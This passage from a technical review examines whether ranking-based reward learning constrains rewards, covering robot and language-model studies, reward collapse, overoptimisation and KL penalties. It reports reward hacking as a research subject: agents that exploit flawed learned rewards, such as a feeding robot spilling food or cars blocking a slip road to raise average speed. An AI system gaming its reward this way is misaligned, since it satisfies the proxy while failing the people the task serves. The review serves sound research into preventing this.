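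A distractor can do harm even if it has no correlation with the reward. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) added random noise features to the inputs of five simulated control tasks, in one case increasing the number of features from 17 to 171. Ordinary preference learners did worse as the share of noise rose, presumably because a finite set of comparisons always contains some chance correlations. The researchers proposed keeping only a fifth of the connections from the inputs and regularly replacing the weakest ones. This improved the final return in all 15 combinations of task and learning algorithm, although noise that imitated the real features was harder to filter out. Part of the damage was to the policy network, since removing connections from the reward model alone did significantly worse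 than removing them from both networks.

Increasing **model capacity** did not reliably improve the policy. Performance rose steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, it first rose and then fell below that of the smallest network. Tien and colleagues also used EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions, to compare learned rewards with the true reward. A larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on states like those in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that agents reached (0.707 against 0.598). Increasing capacity could also lead to a larger shift between the training data and the states that agents reached.

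**Label noise** sharply lowered policy performance while test accuracy stayed high. The researchers simulated four imperfect judges: one who errs more often on close comparisons, one who gives less weight to early rewards, one who skips pairs in which both runs are bad, and one who answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time. With the first and third judges, test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect judge, yet the policies were far worse. The first judge mislabelled less than 3 per cent of the pairs. More data from this judge made the policy even worse, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed. The shift grew in three of four comparisons, most of all in Feeding with distractors, where it rose from 4.7 to 13.2.

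**Hidden features** are parts of the true reward that the reward model cannot observe. In Feeding, an agent trained with a reward model that could not observe what happened to the food learned to bring the spoon to the mouth and spill its contents. Its success rate was 0.040, compared with 0.973 when the reward model observed everything, and the shift rose from 4.7 to 45.7. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. Here the learned reward was already far from the true one on the training states, with an EPIC distance of 0.684, compared with 0.165 when the reward model observed everything. The success rate of 0.973 is much higher than the 0.603 in the main experiment, probably because of a larger network.

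**Complex features** depend on several inputs. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network's inputs contained all the information needed to work this out, but it still failed after the researchers gave it more data, more capacity, perfect labels and no distractors. When they added an input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred, performance rose sharply and the shift fell from 15.6 to 8.6. They suspect that the network tends to learn simple correlations that hold throughout a run instead of a rule that combines many variables and applies only at certain moments.

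### Which part of the 2019 claim fails

These results refute the strong form of part (b), that many pairwise constraints are enough to make a network order unseen trajectories correctly. A weaker form holds for unseen trajectories from the same source, which the networks ordered correctly in 93 to 98 per cent of pairs. But they misordered the trajectories that mattered most, those an agent produced by maximising the learned reward.

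The experiments do not contradict part (a), that a strict ranking excludes the all-zero reward. None of the learned rewards was trivial, and they contained a good deal of information about reaching, feeding and scratching. But they had a different defect that a ranking over the available runs could not remove. The experiments also refute only the claim that pairs *always* suffice. In HalfCheetah, a few thousand pairs did produce a reward that ranked policies in roughly the same order as the true reward.

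*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also argues that for language models, as well as robots, a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs does not guarantee good behaviour after optimisation.

### The reply from coverage

A defender of the ranking could answer that the training data had many comparisons but too few runs that passed behind the head. With enough of these runs, the signed distance would misorder many training pairs, and the ranking loss would push the network towards the absolute distance. The theoretical bounds on coverage also support this answer. Tien and colleagues stress coverage, but they did not run the most direct test, which would replace some ordinary runs with runs behind the head while keeping the number of comparisons fixed.

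For Reacher, runs with injected noise led to policies as good as or better than those from runs by successive training checkpoints, the source T-REX used, so the failure didn't come from choosing the worse of the two. Both kinds of run come from an agent that is either trying to reach the target or acting randomly, and neither is likely to include an arm that spins at full speed for a whole run.

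McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) provide the best support for the reply in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They collected comparisons while an agent trained on HalfCheetah, then froze the learned reward and used it to train a new agent from scratch. They varied the first agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. When the first agent trained for longer, it performed better, but the new agent performed worse.

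McKinney and colleagues looked at the data to find out why. Most segments in the 8-million-step dataset came from a competent agent and had high true rewards, while those in the 1-million-step dataset ranged from bad to good. A new agent moves badly at first, and the larger dataset contains little about which bad movements are better than others. This supports part (c) of the claim, because the poor runs made the reward more useful when the number of comparisons was equal. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the same change had no clear effect in the researchers' small grid environments.

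One of those environments has two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent rarely went outside, so the comparisons barely constrained the reward there, and a single network sometimes gave an outside state a higher reward than any state inside. Some new agents then went outside and earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first one. If the networks' errors are independent, averaging five of them reduces the typical error to 1/√5, or about 45 per cent, of a single network's, so an extreme value is less likely. T-REX also averaged networks for its robots. Averaging restrains the reward in unvisited states without relying on the ranking.

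Coverage can also improve without additional labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) includes a small test in which a language model picks the odd one out among five foods. If four of the five are always fruits, "not a fruit" is a perfect rule, but it is useless for a list of vegetables. A reward model trained only on labelled lists of one kind often did no better than chance on other kinds. A model trained on the same labels plus unlabelled lists of the new kind learned the correct rule.

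### Asking for new comparisons

Nobody can list in advance all the states that an optimiser might find. One possible remedy is to ask the judge about the states the agent reaches during training. Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment. In each round, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with all the original runs, and then continued to train both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

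They also tried to keep the agent near the data by adding a penalty for distribution shift to the learned reward. None of the penalty strengths they tested helped, and performance got worse because the agent could exploit the penalty too. The penalty came from a classifier that was fixed before policy training began. Rank2Reward uses a similar term with more success, and its classifier keeps learning from the states the agent reaches.

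A later study, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), had better results with new comparisons, but it started from a reward that a person had written. It used four environments in which a plausible reward leads to bad behaviour. In one, a fleet of self-driving cars earns reward for the average speed on a motorway and learns to block the slip road so other cars can't join. In every round, the method compares runs of the latest policy with runs of a reference policy, such as one cloned from a few human drivers. It then learns a correction $g$ to add to the original reward.

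The ranking leaves open how to correct a mistake. Suppose that the original reward gives the blocking run 12 and the human-like run 8, and the judge prefers the latter. The correction could raise the second run to 13 or lower the first to 7. Raising it would also reward the reference policy's bad habits. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add two terms to the ranking loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{rank}} + \lambda_1\,\overline{\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]}_{\text{right}} + \lambda_2\,\overline{\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

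The bars denote averages over the pairs that the original reward ordered correctly or incorrectly. The first added term discourages unnecessary corrections. The second discourages changes to the better run's reward, so the correction mostly lowers the worse run's reward. Both weights shrink over time in case the assumptions behind them are false.

Within the available number of comparisons, this method matched or beat every alternative in all four environments and surpassed the reference policy in each. Learning a reward from scratch with new comparisons was less stable. Its performance sometimes fell as comparisons accumulated, so a user without access to the true reward could not tell when to stop. Comparisons between the latest policy and the reference supplied the missing coverage, and the added terms regularised the repaired reward. With the plain ranking loss, the repaired rewards were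 much less stable and the policies were worse.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By then the judge has compared runs from both policies. If the learned policy were worse, the repaired reward would rank it lower, and the agent would no longer prefer it. The proof assumes that the judge makes no errors, that the reward fits every answer, and that the judge compares all the runs either policy can produce. It doesn't guarantee that the policy is close to the best. The experiments used simulated judges and three random seeds. In a glucose-control task, training for much longer on the repaired reward made the policy worse.

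### Choosing which runs to rank

New comparisons can also come from existing runs. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six grid worlds in which a misleading feature accompanies the goal. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Recorded agents usually walk straight to the goal and stop, so calm water is a good sign that an agent has arrived. But the water also becomes calm if the agent stops anywhere else. In the other three, the goal usually has the same position or colour during training, but that position or colour varies in the test. At most a tenth of the recorded runs have low returns, as one would expect where failures have serious consequences.

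The paper's method, IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), uses some of its comparisons on random pairs. It then picks the run whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the network's weights, inserts it into a sorted list by asking the judge for comparisons, and infers its order relative to every other run in the list. The standard method uses all its comparisons on random pairs. The table gives average true returns over five training runs, with the probability that an advantage that large would arise by chance.

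| Task | Misleading feature | Random pairs | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Calm water | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, varying goal | Position | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | Colour | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | Position | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

IMPEC had the higher average in every task, but only one of the differences was statistically clear. Most of the advantage came from fewer complete failures, in which the agent pursued the misleading feature. In 25 runs of an ablation, the standard method failed six times and IMPEC twice.

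In the ablation, removing the derived comparisons left fewer pairs and raised IMPEC's failures from two to three. A small effect is expected, since derived comparisons follow from the others, but with counts this small, chance could account for the ablation results. In the lava task with a varying goal, IMPEC led to a better reward than the standard method even though its data contained fewer distinct runs (405 against 538), so which runs the judge compared mattered more than how many distinct runs there were.

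With more random pairs, the standard method eventually became as consistent as IMPEC, but it needed 1,500 and still sometimes failed with 900. IMPEC started with 150. A large number of comparisons can therefore overcome a misleading correlation if the correlation does not hold in some of the runs.

### When every pair has the same flaw

If no run breaks the correlation, more pairs of the same kind provide no evidence against it. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm handle the larger of two cubes. In the pick-up task, the larger cube was red and the smaller one blue in every training pair. The researchers then swapped the colours.

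A reward model trained on camera images from this task alone ordered 83.3 per cent of new pairs correctly with the original colours and 16.7 per cent with the colours swapped. The two figures add up to 100, as expected if the model relied entirely on colour. In a similar task, where the robot pulled the cube, swapping the colours reduced accuracy from 100 to 5.3 per cent.

Hwang and colleagues also trained one model on both picking and placing, with the cubes' positions, sizes and colours as inputs. In the placing task the larger cube was blue, so the data contained some evidence that colour was not what mattered, though never within a single task. When the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000, accuracy with swapped colours rose only from 57.3 to 69.3 per cent for picking and from 66.7 to 76.7 per cent for placing.

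Their remedy is to have the judge give a reason, here "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$ and the description of the task into a vector $\theta$. The reward model represents a trajectory as a vector $\phi$, with a predicted return of $\phi\cdot\theta$, and splits it into a part along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

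The ranking loss applies only to $\phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta$. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference in $\phi_{\perp}\cdot\theta$ between the two trajectories, to keep anything outside the reason from accounting for the judge's choice. With 2,000 comparisons, this version reached 91.3 per cent for picking and 92.0 per cent for placing with swapped colours. With 1,000 comparisons per task and reasons for only a quarter of them, it reached 78.3 per cent for picking, compared with 54.0 per cent for a model trained on that task alone without reasons.

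The reasons add information that the ranking does not contain, so the improvement is not evidence that ranking works as a regulariser. A program produced these reasons, which were always correct and, in this test, identified the one feature that mattered, whereas people's reasons may be vague or wrong.

In a separate set of manipulation tasks, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a reward model's accuracy on pairs from outside its training distribution and the success of the resulting policy. Testing on such pairs may therefore predict policy quality much better than an ordinary held-out test. But their policies learned from fixed recordings, which limited how far they could stray. A developer also has to know or guess which correlation in the training data the new pairs should break.

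## Evidence from large reward models for language and robots

Most of the reward models discussed so far were small networks trained from scratch on a single task. Developers now often start from a large network already trained on images or text, and train it further on progress labels, rankings or scores. This pretraining also constrains the reward, since a network that already recognises drawers, for example, is likely to give similar rewards to videos of two different drawers closing. Any regularising effect of the ranking would be in addition to this.

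### Progress labels and failed robot runs

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a general reward model for robots, starting from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The reward model takes a video and an instruction such as "fold the towel", and estimates at each frame how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. A robot in training can use this estimate as its reward.

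The easiest way to label training data for such a model is by time. In a successful video of $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets a progress label of $t/T$, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. Failed runs can't be labelled this way. If a robot lifts a marker, carries it halfway to the pen holder and drops it, the last frame should not get 1, but it is hard to say whether it should get 0, 0.2 or 0.4. A developer who relies on progress labels therefore has to pay for annotation or leave the failed runs out. If the failed runs are left out, the model is trained only on videos in which later frames are better, and a reward that rises with elapsed time fits these videos perfectly.

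A comparison avoids the problem, because a successful run is better than a failed run of the same task whatever value the failed run should get. Liang and colleagues generated three kinds of pairs without asking people for new judgements: better and worse runs of the same task, videos of different tasks with an instruction that matched only one of them, and successful videos with copies in which part of the action ran backwards. They also gave the reversed parts falling progress labels and labelled the videos that didn't match the instruction as zero progress.

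The training loss has three terms, one each for progress, preference and recognising success. The ranking loss in T-REX compares the summed rewards of two trajectories, whereas the preference term here uses a separate output that predicts which of two videos is better after the network reads them together. The robot's reward comes from the progress output, so the preferences affect it only through the large network that both outputs share. All videos have eight frames during training, which stops the model from judging quality by length.

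The training data contains about 1.06 million videos from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. About 140,000 of the videos, or 13 per cent, come from sources that mix successes and failures. Liang and colleagues used only the preference term for several other sources, including 108,000 videos of a two-armed mobile robot. The recordings continued for varying times after the task was finished, so time-based labels would have been wrong.

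### Training with and without preferences

Liang and colleagues trained several versions of the model to measure what each part contributed, and tested them in two settings. In the simulated setting, they trained the models on 1,709 successful demonstrations, adding 1,929 failed runs for one version, and tested them on unseen tasks. In the other setting, they trained the models on the full dataset, with or without its failures, and tested them on real robots in new scenes.

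In the table, "time" is the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful videos. "Order" is Kendall's τ, which measures how well final rewards rank failed, mediocre and successful runs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a ranking no better than chance.

| Training | Simulation: time | Simulation: order | Real robots: time | Real robots: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
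| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Preferences added, no failed runs | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Failed runs added | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Same losses, smaller network without vision-language pretraining | 0.48 | −0.14 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The model trained only on progress did almost as well as the others on successful videos but ordered runs of different quality poorly. On the real robots, its τ was 0.31, which means that it put about 66 per cent of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. Adding preferences to the training raised this to about 77 per cent, and then adding failed runs raised it to 82 per cent. Both additions improved the ordering on each of the six real-robot test sets.

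The step from the second row to the third keeps the losses and adds failed runs, so it mainly measures the benefit of more varied data. The step from the first row to the second comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking because the demonstrations stay the same, but the reversed videos still show the network sequences that no demonstration contains. The artificial failures contributed more than the real ones. When Liang and colleagues removed one kind of pair at a time from the full model, τ on the real robots fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without reversed videos, 0.56 without mismatched instructions and 0.59 without suboptimal runs.

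The last row suggests that many comparisons are not enough to make a network generalise. This network had about 500 million parameters and used frozen pretrained encoders for its images and text, but most of it started untrained. It ordered new runs no better than chance, even though it was trained with the same losses and its data included the failed runs. Its smaller size may explain some of the difference. Pretraining on general images and text was not enough either. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the original vision-language model on 11,000 runs from another dataset, τ was at most 0.10, compared with about 0.80 when they started from their own reward model.

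They also tried the Bradley-Terry loss, in which the network scores each video separately. On the real robots, τ was 0.33, close to the 0.31 of the model trained without preferences, but the average gap between the final rewards of successes and failures was still three times as large (0.24 against 0.08). So most of the improvement in ordering depended on letting the network examine both videos at once. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) reports a smaller difference for images of vehicles in generated driving scenes, where a model that compared two images jointly predicted 95 per cent of held-out preferences and one that scored them separately predicted 91 per cent. Both models learned from rankings, so joint comparison can help for reasons unrelated to the ranking objective.

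Better ordering also led to faster learning in a small test on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Agents learned fastest with the reward model trained on preferences and failed runs, needing a quarter to half as much experience as agents rewarded only for success. Liang and colleagues chose tasks that agents could eventually master with the success reward alone, so the test measures only speed of learning and does not show whether a learned reward can mislead an agent permanently.

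### High preference accuracy without better policies

In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) doubt that comparing whole runs gives a robot the information it needs. A failed run may contain good progress, and a successful one may include a dropped object that the robot picks up again. The outcome shows which run was better, but not when the robot gained or lost progress. They therefore annotated events within each run. If a cup slips from the gripper, the frames after the fall must have lower progress than the frame before it.

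The robots receive a reward for success plus potential-based shaping, with predicted progress as the potential. Each step therefore adds $\gamma$ times the next prediction, minus the current prediction. Suppose $\gamma = 0.998$ and a robot drops a cup when predicted progress is 0.60. If the next prediction rises to 0.62 despite the drop, the robot receives about +0.02. If it falls to 0.30, the robot receives about −0.30. A poor progress model can slow learning, but because the shaping is potential-based, it does not change which policy is optimal. In T-REX's Atari games, by contrast, the learned reward is the agent's only reward.

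In a controlled experiment, Nie and colleagues took a vision-language model already trained on time labels from successful runs and trained copies of it further, each with a different loss. They then used each version to train robots on four simulated tasks. The preference version learned from pairs of one successful and one failed run, and the event version used the same additional runs. The table gives the robots' success rate in per cent, averaged over all of training and over five runs.

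| Reward | Task 1 | Task 3 | Task 7 | Task 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 1.4 | 30.4 | 3.5 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| Progress | 6.6 | 29.4 | 5.5 | 37.0 | 19.6 |
| Progress and preferences | 16.1 | 31.0 | 6.0 | 24.4 | 19.4 |
| Event order | 6.8 | 13.4 | 1.1 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
| Progress and event order | 24.2 | 48.9 | 19.8 | 53.8 | 36.7 |

Adding preferences made no difference on average. It appeared to help on task 1 and hurt on task 9, but the standard deviations on these tasks ranged from 8 to 25 points, so neither change is reliable. Success at the end of training was also nearly the same, at 46.1 per cent without preferences and 46.9 per cent with them.

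The network's preference output picked the successful run in 98.3 per cent of held-out pairs from these four tasks, averaged by task. But the robots used the progress output, which preferences improved only slightly. After a lasting loss of progress, the progress output was lower than before the loss in 48.6 per cent of comparisons with preferences, 41.6 per cent without them and 54.5 per cent with event order. This resembles reward misidentification, except that the accurate predictions and the reward come from separate outputs.

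### A nearly constant reward from order alone

The version trained further on event order alone shows how training on comparisons can leave a reward degenerate. It ordered 58.9 per cent of these frames correctly, more than any other version, but its predictions all lay between about 0.001 and 0.005. Differences this small have almost no effect when added to a success reward of 1. The robots therefore learned largely from the success reward, and the gap between their average of 8.3 and the 14.9 for that reward alone is probably mostly chance. This makes a difference of several points in this experiment weak evidence.

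The form of the loss probably explains the collapse. For a loss of progress that the robot never makes good, Nie and colleagues penalise

$$\big[\,p_t - \bar p_a + 0.1\,\big]_+^2,$$

where $p_t$ is the prediction after the loss, $\bar p_a$ is the prediction before it, and the brackets replace negative values with zero. Training changes only $p_t$ in response to this penalty, treating $\bar p_a$ as fixed. If both are 0.5, the penalty lowers $p_t$ and does nothing to raise $\bar p_a$. Since one network produces both predictions and the frames look alike, $\bar p_a$ tends to fall as well, and the next update lowers $p_t$ again. Once everything is close to zero, a penalty of at most about 0.01 remains for these events. The penalties for the other kinds of event are nearly zero for a constant prediction.

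Time labels prevented this collapse by requiring predictions to rise from 0 to 1 in successful runs. Predictions varied by about 0.51 within a run with time labels, compared with 0.002 with event order alone.

### Why the two robot studies disagree

Liang and colleagues mainly tested whether final rewards put whole runs in the right order, which is close to what a reward model learns from preferences. Nie and colleagues tested whether changes in reward from one moment to the next helped a robot learn. A model can improve on the first test without improving on the second.

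The studies also used different pairs. Nie and colleagues compared only successes with failures, while Liang and colleagues included reversed videos, and removing those pairs did the most harm. A reversed video shows exactly where progress is lost, and its labels fall at that point, so it is more like an annotated event than an overall judgement of a run. This local information may account for some of the improvement that Liang and colleagues attribute to preferences.

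The amount of training also differed. The large reward model trained for 6,500 updates of 64 pairs each, or 416,000 pairs counting repeats, while the preference version in the controlled experiment trained on 28,000. More comparisons from more varied sources might have changed the preference version's progress output further.

Nie and colleagues tested the complete model of Liang and colleagues after adapting it to each group of tasks. In simulation, robots succeeded more often with it than with the success reward alone in two groups of tasks (60.6 against 47.4 per cent, and 40.9 against 26.8) and less often in the other two (34.0 against 36.8, and 56.4 against 66.4). On real robots, it raised success from 23.3 to 37.8 per cent for precise insertion and from 66.7 to 81.7 per cent for moving objects. These figures include the effects of the model's progress labels and pretraining, so we cannot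 tell from them what its preference loss contributed. Nie and colleagues' own model, which their paper introduces, did best in all of these averages.

### Ranked answers in language models

In a language model, a trajectory is the text of an answer. The prompt is the starting state, each new piece of text is an action, and the reward usually comes once, for the complete answer. A ranking compares several answers to the same prompt, often only two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small added layer that turns its final internal state into a score. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) still calls the Bradley-Terry loss the default for training on ranked pairs of answers.

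If a reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, its rewards may not be comparable across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same number to the rewards of all answers to one prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. That number can differ between prompts, so a reward model might give a reward of 2 to a good answer to a medical question and 7 to a bad answer to a cooking question, and still order every training pair correctly. This is harmless when a language model chooses only among answers to one prompt, but it matters if a developer uses the same minimum score for every prompt to decide which answers are good enough to publish.

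### Reward collapse

The rankings also don't specify how far apart the rewards for each prompt's answers should be. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2023) showed that training can then produce the same spread of rewards for every prompt. This is undesirable because the spread should depend on the prompt. Answers to an arithmetic question are mostly right or wrong, so their rewards should form two groups, while the quality of short stories varies continuously.

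The argument is short. Suppose a judge ranks $n$ answers to each prompt, rewards must lie in a fixed range, and the network is flexible enough to choose the rewards for each prompt independently. Training then minimises, separately for each prompt,

$$-\sum_{i \text{ better than } j} U(r_i - r_j),$$

where $U$ is a function that increases with the gap between the better and the worse answer. The prompt does not appear in this expression. The best rewards therefore depend only on each answer's rank, and the third-best story gets the same reward as the third-best answer to the arithmetic question.

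For example, a judge might rank four answers to each prompt in a strict order, with $U$ as the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability. If rewards can range from 0 to 5, the best fit is 0, 1.6, 3.4 and 5 for every prompt. If they can range only from 0 to 1, the best fit is 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the two worst answers tie and the two best answers tie despite the strict ranking. They tie because each middle answer takes part in three comparisons, and two of them pull it towards the nearer end of the range.

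Unlike the all-zero reward, a collapsed reward can order many answers correctly. It is degenerate in a narrower sense, because the size of the gaps between the answers' rewards contains no information about the prompt. This matters when a language model trains on the reward, since a wider gap pushes the model harder towards the better answer.

Song and colleagues address this by choosing a different $U$ for each kind of prompt. A nearly linear function pushes rewards to the two ends of the range, which suits questions with right and wrong answers. A function such as $-1/(r_i-r_j)$ penalises narrow gaps heavily, so the rewards are nearly evenly spaced (0, 0.32, 0.68 and 1 for four answers), which suits open-ended prompts better. The kind of prompt has to be determined from something other than the ranking.

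The mathematical argument still holds under its assumptions, but ordinary training may not satisfy them. Collapse requires a network that can fit every prompt separately and training that continues almost to convergence. Developers often stop after one pass over the data, and many prompts have just one pair of answers. With one pair and no limit on the rewards, the gap between the two rewards instead keeps growing, which is the problem iterative data smoothing is meant to prevent. Reward collapse is distinct from the preference collapse studied in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), which cites Song and colleagues. Preference collapse happens in the language model trained on the reward, where the preferences of a minority may have almost no effect.

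### Scores against comparisons

If ranking had a strong regularising effect of its own, reward models trained on comparisons should generalise better than models trained on scores for the same answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) tested this with two versions of the HelpSteer2 dataset that contain the same answers. People rated the answers in one version and chose the better of two in the other. Across the language models tested, regression on the ratings outperformed Bradley-Terry training on the comparisons by a large margin. An earlier comparison found the two methods about equal for models with around 70 billion parameters, so the advantage of ratings may shrink as models grow.

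This is evidence against a general advantage for ranking, but the labels differed as well as the loss. Ratings show how much better one answer is than another, and regression can learn from two equally good answers, whereas the comparison version omits pairs that people could not tell apart. A cleaner test would convert the ratings into rankings and train on both, keeping the people, answers and judgements the same. The experiment also compared the reward models themselves, and a reward model that does better on this measure need not produce a better language model after optimisation.

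*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why regression can produce good rankings. Let $g$ be the true score of an answer and $r$ the predicted score, with a mean squared error of $\text{MSE}$. If both scores are off by a little, their difference can be off by at most the sum of the two errors. The slope of the Bradley-Terry probability is never more than 1/4, so averaging over pairs gives

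$$\mathbb E\,\big|P_r - P_g\big| \;\le\; \tfrac14\,\mathbb E\,\big|(r_A-r_B)-(g_A-g_B)\big| \;\le\; \tfrac12\sqrt{\text{MSE}},$$

where $P_r$ and $P_g$ are the predicted and true probabilities that answer A beats answer B. With a mean squared error of 0.04, the predicted probability is wrong by at most 0.1 on average.

Accurate scores imply accurate comparisons, but accurate comparisons only partly determine the scores. For example, adding 10 to a prompt's otherwise perfect rewards leaves all its comparisons correct but raises the squared error from 0 to 100. The bound assumes that people can give meaningful scores. It also covers only answers like those in the data, so it gives no guarantee for either kind of training on the unusual answers that a language model may produce when it optimises the reward.

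### Overoptimisation

When a language model trains on a learned reward, the predicted reward usually keeps rising, while the true quality of its answers may rise at first and later fall. This is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a large reward model in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's comparisons, optimised language models for the smaller models' rewards, and scored the results with the large model.

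One of their methods generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. As $n$ grows, the selected answers differ more and more from the original model's typical output. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. The true reward, relative to its starting value, followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

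which rises until $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the result, but the reward models had all learned from comparisons and still became misleading under strong optimisation. Ranking therefore did not remove the problem, and nor did pretraining. The experiment did not include reward models trained on scores, so it cannot show whether those would have failed earlier or later.

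The experiments on iterative data smoothing give more direct evidence about the objective. Softer labels for the same comparisons reduced the decline, so at least part of the decline came from fitting the rankings too closely.

### Restraints that developers add

Developers limit overoptimisation mainly by subtracting a penalty from the reward to keep the new language model close to the original. The penalty grows with the KL divergence between the two models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that without this penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward, even if the reward model is perfect. The model then loses the variety and often the fluency of its original output.

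With a penalty of strength $\beta$ (a different constant from the one above), the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of answer $y$. An answer that the original model would hardly ever give needs an enormous reward to become common. Suppose that a string of nonsense has an original probability of one in a billion, and the reward model wrongly gives it a reward of 10 and everything else 0. With $\beta = 1$, the new model produces the string about once in 45,000 answers. The penalty thus protects against arbitrary rewards for unfamiliar answers, which a ranking of familiar answers cannot do.

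This protection depends on the scale of the reward, which the ranking loss tends to inflate when its labels are clean. If further training doubles all the rewards, the nonsense string has a reward of 20, and the new model produces it about a third of the time. To keep the penalty effective, a developer has to control the scale of the reward separately or strengthen the penalty to match. Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the original model, and compared its effect to stopping training early.

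Other methods restrain the rewards themselves. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares coding agents' attempts at the same task, sorted into groups by outcome, and fits a Bradley-Terry score to each attempt. It penalises the squared scores and re-centres the scores after each fitting step. Without the penalty, the best score for an attempt that won all its comparisons would be infinite. With two attempts, one win and a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared scores, the best scores are about +0.8 and −0.8, which gives the winner an 84 per cent chance of winning again. For a group of eight attempts, the method makes 20 of the 28 possible comparisons, matching attempts over several rounds as in a chess tournament.

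The robot reward models rely on similar measures. Liang and colleagues used weight decay (a form of weight penalty) and dropout in the output layers. Nie and colleagues also used both, and kept the robot's policy close to a pretrained one by allowing only small corrections to the pretrained policy's actions.
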